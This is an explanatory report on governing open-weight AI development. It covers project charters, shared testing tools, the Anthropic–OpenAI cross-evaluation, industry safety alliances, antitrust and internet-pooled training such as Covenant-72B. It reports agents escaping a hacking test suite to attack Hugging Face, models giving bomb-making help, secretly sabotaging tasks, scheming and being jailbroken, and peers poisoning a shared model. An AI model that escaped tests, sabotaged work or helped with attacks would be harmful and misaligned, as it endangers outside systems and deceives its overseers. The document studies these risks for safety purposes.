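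The founding announcement lists what the members will contribute but gives no rules for settling disputes. Nvidia owns the computers and the product line, so it probably makes the final decisions, and the coalition therefore looks more like a company project with selected helpers than a partnership of equals. On 1 December, Nvidia said that the first of the new models, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027 and that cybersecurity partners had joined the coalition. These partners' knowledge could make the models better at defending computer systems, but possibly also at attacking them. It would be useful to know which member, if any, could delay a release because of that risk.

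### How far the building of models has spread

On 28 February 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 2.67 million public model repositories, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026). Hardly anyone uses most of these models, although their number makes model-building look very widespread. Linåker and colleagues cite research that found that 1 per cent of models on the site accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. Using data up to August 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 49.6 per cent of all downloads to 2,875 models, about 0.15 per cent of the 1.88 million then available.

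Download counts can understate use as well as exaggerate it. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines, which counts as one download however many people use it. But they also found that other usage data follow much the same pattern, so better counting would probably change the percentages without removing the concentration.

Linåker and colleagues also cite research that describes developers on Hugging Face as "nomadic", because they gather around a model when it appears and soon leave for a newer one. These developers often ask for documentation, support or wider access instead of improving the model. Traditional open source software more often has a stable community that maintains it. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group said that many open source AI projects last only a month or two. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in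 an old model, the people who knew it best may have left even though copies are still in use.

Sharing has done most to widen the use of models, though some people still cannot get access. The Ant Group developer could not apply for a Llama licence because he was in mainland China. People have also adapted models widely. A Meta developer estimated that Llama models had been fine-tuned and republished about 60,000 times. AI Singapore sees its work as a foundation, 70 per cent complete, that others can finish for their own needs. The Indonesian company GoTo used that work to build a customer service assistant in Javanese and Sundanese.

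Pretraining has spread much less, because it still takes a lot of computing power. BigScience relied on a French public supercomputer and Apertus on a Swiss one, while OpenGPT-X used 800,000 GPU-hours of publicly funded computing to train its 7-billion-parameter model, Teuken. Groups without the backing of a state or a company have few options, although permissionless training, which anyone with suitable hardware can join, is an attempt to give them one. No community-led projects appear on the list of 250 popular models, which suggests that pretraining is still far from accessible to most such groups.

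### What a charter should settle before training

Linåker and colleagues were struck by how little their findings contained about safety, though this may partly be because they asked about collaboration, motives and governance. Still, a project that has not assigned responsibility for safety before training will have to do so when the model is finished and everyone wants to release it. A written charter can settle this in advance, along with four other decisions.

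Admission is easier to manage if the charter distinguishes levels of access. BigScience let all participants read its working documents but allowed only the members of a group to edit that group's files. A project can let anyone join its discussions but strictly limit who receives the weights, because a person with a complete copy can publish it whatever the charter says. Someone must have the authority to grant and withdraw each level of access.

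Someone also needs the power to approve or refuse each data source. This decision needs a deadline before training begins, because deleting a document afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. BigScience wanted to agree on how to govern its data before collecting any, but the fixed computing period forced it to do both at once. Its data governance group published its proposals in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* in June 2022, three months after training had started.

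A consensus rule is too slow for stopping a training run. Leaving Olmo 3's 1,024 GPUs idle for three days while a committee deliberates would cost about $147,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The engineer on duty should be able to pause the run for a technical fault, and whoever is responsible for safety should be able to pause it if a test reveals an unexpected ability. The charter also has to specify who can restart the run, because otherwise whichever partner controls the computers will decide.

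Signing off the safety tests is a separate job from running them, and the person who signs off should not need the release for a thesis, a product or a grant report. The partners should choose the tests, and decide which results would block a release, before they see any scores, because it is very tempting to set the limit just above the model's score.

The charter should name who may release the weights, including those of unfinished versions, and require that they stay private until that person or group agrees. Public funding can conflict with this rule. Developers at the National Library of Norway and Fraunhofer IAIS told Linåker and colleagues that they publish their work because taxpayers paid for it. Publishing taxpayer-funded work is a good principle for most research, but a grant that requires publication by a certain date can override the safety tests unless the partners negotiate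 an exception first.

In a hypothetical case, two universities, a startup and a national computing centre train a model together. Their charter specifies who admits contributors, approves data and can stop the run, but not who decides on safety and publication. It commits the partners only to testing the model and releasing it openly. When training ends on 1 March, each partner receives a full copy of the weights.

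On 10 March, testers at one university report that the model turned 9 out of 40 recent security fixes into working attacks. They want to delay the release by two months so that users can install the fixes. The startup replies that an existing open model can do this for 6 out of 40, so the release would add little danger. The computing centre says its grant requires publication by 31 March, and the other university has no opinion. Nobody knows whether the testers can block the release or only advise against it.

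On 28 March, the startup publishes its copy, because it has a product to launch and the charter does not forbid it. The universities object, and the startup removes the files the next morning, but strangers have already downloaded them 400 times.

Two more rules would have prevented this. The first would name one person to sign off the tests and set a limit in advance, such as no more than two attacks beyond what the best existing open model can carry out. The second would keep the complete weights at the computing centre until that person had signed and three of the four partners had voted to publish. The project's model carried out three more attacks, so it would have failed. The startup could still have argued that the limit was too strict, but it would have had to persuade its partners before anyone outside the project had a copy.

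## Sharing tools and safety findings between developers

Developers can help one another without building a model together. Many publish the software they use for training and testing, and lose little by doing so. Rivals also share some of what they learn about their models' dangers, but far more cautiously.

### Training frameworks

A frontier-scale model does not fit on one GPU. During training, the computer typically stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the weight itself, the change it is about to make and running averages that steady these changes. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that comes to:

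**32 billion weights × 16 bytes = 512 gigabytes**

A common training chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven chips before it processes any text. A training framework is software that divides a model among chips and coordinates their work. Nvidia's framework, Megatron-LM, first published in 2019, splits the large multiplications inside each layer among several chips and then combines the results. EleutherAI built its own framework, GPT-NeoX, on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that saves memory, and used it to train the Pythia models. BigScience wanted an alternative to private corporate models, but it also relied on corporate software, combining Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed to train BLOOM.

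A newcomer writing its own training framework would need months of work from experienced engineers, and the result might be slow. At half the speed, training the larger Olmo 3 model would have cost nearly $2 million more. Publishing a general framework adds little danger, because few people have the chips to train a frontier-scale model with it.

### Test suites and training environments

EleutherAI also maintains LM Evaluation Harness, a program that runs models through a large collection of published tests. It saves a newcomer from writing separate code for each test and makes the scores easier to compare. Small choices in scoring can change a score considerably. On a multiple-choice question, one program may check which letter the model assigns the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. In 2023, Hugging Face found that the same Llama model scored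 about 64 per cent on a widely used exam with one program and 49 per cent with another. A developer comparing its own score with a published one could easily mistake this gap for a difference in ability.

Reinforcement learning needs an environment, which consists of tasks, somewhere to carry them out (such as a simulated computer) and a program that scores the result. Good scorers are hard to write because models can learn to earn points without doing the task. The startup Prime Intellect opened a public collection of environments in August 2025 so that small groups could reuse one another's work.

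An environment for testing a model's hacking skill can also be used to train it. Suppose a test contains 100 programs with security flaws, and a model passes each task by reading a secret file. A tester only needs to run the tasks once and count the files read, but someone with an open-weight model can run them thousands of times and reinforce the actions that succeeded. This takes far less computing than pretraining, so a published hacking test may help a small criminal group more than a published framework would. Publication also makes the test less reliable, because later models may see the tasks in their training data. A sensible compromise is to publish the testing software with some easy examples and give the hardest tasks only to approved testers.

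Anyone who shares a suite of hacking tests also needs to share a safe way of running it, because the agents being tested can escape and attack others. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped from a test on a suite called ExploitGym, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

In May 2024, AISI published Inspect, a general tool for testing models. Inspect keeps the tasks, the model's tools and the scoring separate, so a tester can change one without rewriting the others. It can also run a model's commands in an isolated environment, though the tester has to set up the isolation properly. AISI continues to develop Inspect, and a companion collection contains more than a hundred ready-made tests. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has moved its testing from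 in-house software to Inspect. Sharing software saves both organisations work and makes it easier for them to check each other's results.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Companies keep many of their safety tests private, which protects the tests but means each company can miss problems that another's tests would catch. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's models, and on 27 August they published their results separately. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) reports the results of OpenAI's.

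Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their public APIs, without sharing weights. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on that reasoning.

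For its largest test, Anthropic used a version of Claude trained to help without refusing. This version played the user in invented situations, starting from 250 prompts. Another Claude model scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. One of OpenAI's tests hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. In one case, Opus 4 recognised the trick but revealed the password while explaining that it would not share it.

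| What the test examined | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily; o3 and Sonnet 4 were similarly cautious |
| Excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with this |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on the easier version |
| Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
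| Avoiding false statements | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made more false statements |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The most worrying results involved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were both in public use at the time. When their instructions encouraged misuse, the models gave detailed help with making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a single direct request. Anthropic did not test whether the filters around OpenAI's products would have blocked these answers.

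The results are not a fair ranking of the models. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models on software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts. The Claude models were better at secretly sabotaging a task, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this software. OpenAI reused attacks that people had developed against its own models, which probably made the Claude models look stronger.

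Both companies tested models they had already released, so the exercise could not have delayed a launch. They exchanged results before publishing them, which reduced misunderstandings but may also have softened their criticism of each other. The exercise still uncovered faults without giving a competitor anything it could copy, but it would be more useful before release.

Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They think published tests will reach more developers. That is probably right for tests of flattery, where it does no harm if a developer trains its model to pass. For a hacking test that could also be used as training material, a private exchange is safer. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wants more shared software and common standards, and it thinks government bodies such as AISI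 and CAISI can help.

### Private warnings between companies

A trick that gets round one company's safeguards may also work on another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives its members a way to warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

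The members have good reason to keep these exchanges private, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or whether it has prevented any harm. A university or startup outside the Forum may also publish a model with a flaw that members already know about. The Forum could make this less likely by warning outside developers once its members have fixed their own systems.

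Three of the members have since begun planning a more ambitious body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hoped to start it by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could turn private warnings into rules, but the companies subject to those rules would also design it.

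### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance has far more member companies than the Forum. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, with Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 others. By 4 August, it had over 120 members, including Amazon and Visa. The software company GitLab announced on 19 October, in *Building AI security in the open* (2026), that it had joined too. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source software, now runs the alliance and vets applicants.

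Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined the alliance by October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Three of them had signed the July letter in defence of open weights, but, as Shivam points out, joining the alliance takes more than a signature. Tech.eu also reported doubts about whether rivals would share information. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, responded by pointing to the number of participants and said that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. Companies' interest in joining does not show that they will share anything they would rather keep to themselves.

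The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for regulators, but sets no minimum contribution. Some members have announced their own plans. For example, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) says it will publish the weights of its Grok models. The alliance also has a political purpose. Weatherford said Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the discussion about new laws on open and closed models.

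Members have mostly delivered software. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists many examples. Mistral published Shieldstral, a model that identifies unsafe content. Uber published key parts of a system it uses on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day to reconstruct what an AI agent did and why. But the list doesn't show how much the alliance itself has achieved, because some of the tools are older than the alliance. Microsoft first published PyRIT, which automates test attacks on AI systems, in 2024.

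Several of the tools find weaknesses in software, so they are also useful to attackers. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents Microsoft's MDASH as part of the shared defence. MDASH uses several AI agents to find bugs and prove that an attacker could exploit them. These proofs help defenders decide which bugs to fix first, but someone else could turn them into attacks.

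The alliance's most original contribution is a draft system for reporting accidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). In *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the Linux Foundation compares it to NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation. Companies would report incidents and near misses, and SAFE would warn those affected, look for repeated failures and publish advice. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report an incident to the exchange, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, unless legal or security reasons prevented it.

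SAFE is a draft the alliance has published for comment, and nobody has to follow it yet. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents. Cybersecurity Dive doubts how widely companies will adopt SAFE while OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside, although both have had models escape from tests and break into other companies' systems. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because American regulators generally waive penalties when a pilot promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA, and the Linux Foundation has no such power. A company that reports honestly might therefore be providing evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

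### Why competition law makes rivals cautious

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. The government can prosecute, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. Companies may meet to share information for good reasons, but the same meetings can make it easier for them to agree on prices or on how fast to release new products.

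Suppose laboratory A tells laboratory B that a certain disguised request gets hacking advice out of most models. B repairs its own model, and the two compete as before. If they agree that neither will release a new model before July, customers have to wait, and neither laboratory risks losing them to the other. They may want time for safety tests, but they would make the same agreement if they only wanted to protect their profits. Holland & Knight therefore warn that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output or innovation.

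Some cases fall between these two, such as laboratories exchanging lists of accounts they suspect of distillation. This raises little concern if each laboratory makes its own decision about an account, but if they all agree to refuse the same customer, an innocent startup could lose access to every leading model.

In 2014, American authorities said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law if companies did it properly. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for warnings about AI, but notes that it does not settle whether laboratories may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. The article advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly and keep making their own decisions. According to Holland & Knight, a separate law on cooperative research gives joint projects only partial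 protection.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Competition officials are sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's competition division, thinks existing law already leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet laboratories with specific concerns. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026),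 calling the companies' request a ruse. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing principles were enough.

The sceptics have the better argument about technical warnings, which the 2014 statement largely covers, but they are less convincing about a joint slowdown. A company can't safely rely on an official's remark at a conference, because a later administration may disagree and private parties can sue anyway. Written guidance on particular kinds of cooperation would remove much of this uncertainty without exempting everything companies might want to do together.

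### Legal protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that generally favours free markets, published *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* on 23 October 2026. In it, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for specified conduct, that would let laboratories cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the laboratories would have to release capable open-weight versions of their models to the public on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed independent risk evaluations.

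Gupta and his co-authors argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly. A software company can't plan its products around a release that may never come, but with a schedule it would know when to expect the next model. Many firms could then offer that model on their own servers, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of computing. The institute also prefers American models for security reasons, citing independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards.

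An exemption that lets the strongest companies cooperate could leave everyone else further behind. The proposal is attractive because it pairs the exemption with regular releases, which would give smaller companies something to build on. That only partly answers Ferguson's worry about moats, which he raised before the proposal appeared, because the laboratories would keep their newest models and could still coordinate at the frontier.

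The trade also depends on laboratories wanting the safe harbour enough to publish in exchange for it. If Woodward is right that current law permits genuine safety cooperation, they can already cooperate in that way without publishing anything. They would need the safe harbour mainly for riskier agreements, such as a joint slowdown, which worry competition officials most. A laboratory that objects to open weights could also decline the trade.

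Timing would also be difficult. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so if American laboratories waited a year to publish each model, users could already get something better from China, and few would switch. If they published after three months, their models would be competitive, but defenders would have less time than they do now to fix security flaws, which may be manageable for software companies but too fast for hospitals.

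A fixed release date would put pressure on the evaluators too. They would need the power to delay a release without penalty, and funding that does not come from the laboratories. They would also need to train the model to be as dangerous as possible (worst-case fine-tuning), because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same.

The trade would be safer if evaluations were scheduled instead of releases. A laboratory could submit a model every six months and publish it only if it passed. If it failed, the laboratory could publish a weaker version or try again at the next date. Software companies would have less certainty, but they would know when to expect a decision, and no laboratory would have to release a dangerous model to keep legal protection.

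## Pooling computers across the internet

Some groups without a public supercomputer have tried combining machines that belong to many owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. In March 2026, the company Covenant AI reported the largest training run of this kind up to then, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters.

Large technology companies also spread training across distant sites, but on their own machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this and pooling as separate developments. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines how a company could split a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that it would not need to find as much electricity in one place. That company would still control every chip. Pooling is harder because the computers' owners may not know or trust one another.

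### Why ordinary training needs one fast cluster

At each step of training, each chip takes a share of a batch of text and calculates from it a proposed change to every weight, called a gradient. The chips then combine their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can start the next step until this is done. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second.

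A model has as many gradients as weights, so these exchanges are very large. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that links between machines inside a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, at that speed, each update to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days to send and receive. The run needs some 235,000 updates, so training would last about 5,000 years.

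Waiting for every chip also makes training fragile. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the cluster, so it could replace a faulty chip and restart from the last saved copy. A pool of strangers' machines has no such owner, slower machines delay the rest, and any machine may leave without warning.

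### Exchanging updates less often

The usual remedy is to let each site train alone for a while. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, every site starts with the same weights and takes many steps on its own share of the text. The sites then average the changes in their weights, apply the result to the shared model and start again. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange data a hundredth as often.

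Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run on up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, across three continents. Thirty organisations and individuals supplied machines during the run. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took between one and seven minutes to exchange updates. Prime Intellect also rounded every number they exchanged from 32 bits to 8. The infrequent exchanges and the rounding together cut traffic by a factor of 400.

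Machines could join or leave during training. If one stopped responding for six seconds, the others dropped it and continued. When a new one joined, the rest paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model from one of them. But Prime Intellect approved its contributors, so it had less reason to worry that someone would send bad data.

### How SparseLoCo works

Even at 8 bits per number, each exchange for a 72-billion-parameter model would require sending 72 gigabytes. Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, sends only a small part of that. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) call each participant a peer and describe a round of training as follows.

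1. Each peer copies the shared weights and trains alone for a fixed number of steps, which was 30 for Covenant-72B.
2. It calculates how far its weights have moved:
   **difference = shared weights − local weights**
3. It adds most of what it left unsent in earlier rounds:
   **candidate = 0.95 × leftover + difference**
4. It divides the candidate into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps only the largest in each block (ignoring plus and minus signs) and rounds them:
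   **message = rounded largest values of the candidate**
5. It saves everything the message omits, including what rounding lost:
   **new leftover = candidate − message**
6. All peers average the messages and make the same update:
   **new shared weights = shared weights − outer rate × average message**

The outer rate sets the size of the update. It was 1 for most of the Covenant-72B run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

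Saving the leftover, known as error feedback, ensures that a small change that keeps recurring in the same direction is eventually sent. For example, suppose a peer may send only one value from a block of four, ignoring rounding. In the first round, the difference is (0.9, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3), so the peer sends 0.9 and saves the rest. In the second, the difference is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The peer would send the first value again if it had not saved the leftover, but adding the leftover makes the second value 0.95 × −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.775. This is now the largest in magnitude, so the peer sends it instead.

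Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on small models, mainly one with 512 million parameters. They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. With eight peers and an exchange every 15 steps, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending about 3 per cent of the values, almost matching the 2.69 of ordinary training. Choosing the same number of values at random gave 2.98, so it matters which values the peers send.

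Surprisingly, sending less works better than sending everything. Sarfi and colleagues think this is because the leftover, unsent values do the job of momentum, a technique that carries part of earlier updates forward so that consistent movements build up. DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.87 without momentum. When each peer instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of it after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes what it has sent, the loss stayed at 2.76. This supports their explanation, as does SparseLoCo's worse performance when peers send most of their values and have little left over.

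SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo depends on the settings. Covenant-72B's peers sent only 1.56 per cent of their values and exchanged them every 30 steps. In the small tests with eight peers, SparseLoCo at that percentage did better than DiLoCo when peers exchanged values every 15 steps (2.74 against 2.76) but worse when they exchanged them every 50 (2.89 against 2.81).

### What each peer had to send

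Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the compression settings. Out of each block of 4,096 values, a peer sends 64. Two bits are enough to pick one of four typical sizes for each value, and another 12 bits give its position, because 2¹² is 4,096. Sending the whole block at 32 bits a value would take far more:

**64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits**

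This cuts the data sent each round by a factor of about 146, so for the whole model each peer sends about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. Peers also send data only once every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction to a factor of nearly 4,400. Many clusters exchange 16-bit numbers, and compared with those the reduction is half as large, but still enough to make an internet connection usable.

Each peer also has to download the other peers' messages, which total up to 38 gigabytes when 20 peers take part. The peers exchange messages through Cloudflare's cloud storage, so each one uploads a single file for the others to download instead of sending 19 copies. However, this makes the run dependent on one supplier.

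Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. They say this assumes download speeds of no more than 500 megabits a second, but downloading 38 gigabytes at that speed would take about ten minutes. Either the connections were faster or the 70 seconds does not cover all the communication, so the size of the messages is safer to rely on than the claimed efficiency.

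### How good the model was

Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Lidin and colleagues compared it with INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, two earlier models trained over the internet, and with LLM360 K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which were trained on ordinary clusters. The American company Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network with approved participants.

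| Model | Where training ran | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
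| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers 57 subjects from law to medicine. Guessing gets about 25 per cent on MMLU, and Consilience scored close to that. Covenant-72B did far better than both earlier models trained over the internet and about as well as the two large models trained on clusters.

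Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes and numbers of tokens. Such differences can change the ranking. On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 62.5 before a final training phase on 14 billion tokens of better text, including instructions, mathematics and code, and 67.1 after it. Its lead over the cluster models on this test therefore came from a phase that used little more than one per cent of its training data. A fair test of the method would require training the same model on the same data in a cluster, which would cost about as much again.

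The cluster models were also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers had published much stronger open-weight models by March 2026. The run shows that strangers' machines can train a respectable large model, but not that they can train one people would choose over the best free alternatives.

### Paying strangers and checking their work

Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware take part without approval and paid contributors in tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Payment attracts more machines, but it also attracts people who cheat. They could copy another peer's message, register twice and submit the same work under both names, or send numbers that damage the model.

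The system that is meant to catch them is called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe it for an earlier model with 1.2 billion parameters. A checker called a validator tries out a peer's contribution on a small random sample of text:

**loss score = loss before the contribution − loss after it**

A positive score means the contribution improved the model. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator had time to test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers tested in each round and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess federations rate players who have not all played each other.

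A copied message can get a good loss score too, so Gauntlet also assigns each peer its own text to train on. The validator checks whether the contribution helps more on that text than on a random sample. Suppose an honest peer's work lowers the loss by 0.004 on its assigned text and by 0.003 elsewhere. It passes. A copier's message would lower the loss by about 0.003 on both, because the copier never trained on its own assignment, so over many rounds it would pass only about half the time. Gauntlet keeps a running average in which a pass counts as 1 and a fail as −1:

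**peer score = rating × average on assigned text**

The honest peer's average rises towards 1, while the copier's stays near zero, which reduces its pay. The same test detects someone who submits identical work under two names, because the two names normally have different assignments.

Quicker checks, which cover more of the peers, test for messages that are late, missing or in the wrong format, and for copies of the model that have drifted from the shared one. In the earlier run, each failure cut a peer's average by a quarter. Before dividing the money, Gauntlet also subtracts the lowest score from every score and squares the results. This makes it more profitable to use ten GPUs for one strong contribution than to register ten weak peers.

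Only the best contributions enter the shared model, up to a limit that was 20 per round for Covenant-72B. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work each round and 16.9 had their work used, so the run discarded about three in ten submissions. Some failed the checks, while others came from spare peers that the system keeps ready in case someone drops out. The efficiency figures exclude the electricity used to produce the discarded submissions.

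Lidin and colleagues admit that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour, and that one very bad message might get through before the peer's score falls. To limit the damage, they scale each message so that no single peer can dominate the average. Scaling would not stop an attacker who trains properly on the assigned text and adds a hidden behaviour in small amounts, because the loss would still go down. Poisoned training data poses much the same problem. Gauntlet also rewards better prediction of any text, so it does not detect when a model is learning something dangerous.

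The system is less decentralised than its open membership suggests. In the version that Lidin and colleagues describe for the smaller model, the validator with the most tokens at stake publishes the list of contributors whose work counts and gives newcomers saved copies of the model. They say later versions could distribute these jobs.

Covenant AI left Bittensor, the underlying network, after the run. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of holding far more control over the network than its public image suggests. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI complained that payments to its parts of the network had stopped, and the network's token fell by about 18 per cent. BTC-ECHO stressed that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. Even so, contributors who buy or rent chips in the hope of earning a token bear the risk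 of such disputes.

### Who could join

Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight B200s, which were among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs. Peers need that much hardware because each one trains a complete copy of the model, which takes nearly 1.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per weight. Eight B200s have roughly 1.5 terabytes in total, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes.

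The run lasted about 6,190 rounds of 20 minutes each, or 86 days of computing. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, a price more typical of older chips, using eight GPUs for that long would cost about $33,000. A peer could stay for a shorter period, but it still needed access to a machine of this class. Cloud companies, well-funded startups, some universities and investors with data-centre hardware could therefore join, but a student with a gaming computer could not. Letting people join without permission removes one barrier to building models, but money remains a bigger barrier.

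Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. They give a minimum because an identity on the blockchain can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of separate people or companies might be smaller. Participation was sometimes too low for the original schedule, so the team lengthened the run to reach its target number of tokens.

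### How far this could grow

The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

**6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP**

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but less than half of what the Allen Institute for AI used to train its larger Olmo 3 model in one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B used. Frontier companies have trained stronger models since, and the gap may well have widened.

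In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because somebody has to supply the chips. It looked at two other very large projects that pooled computers. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The machines that mine Bitcoin are worth around $30 billion, enough to build a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

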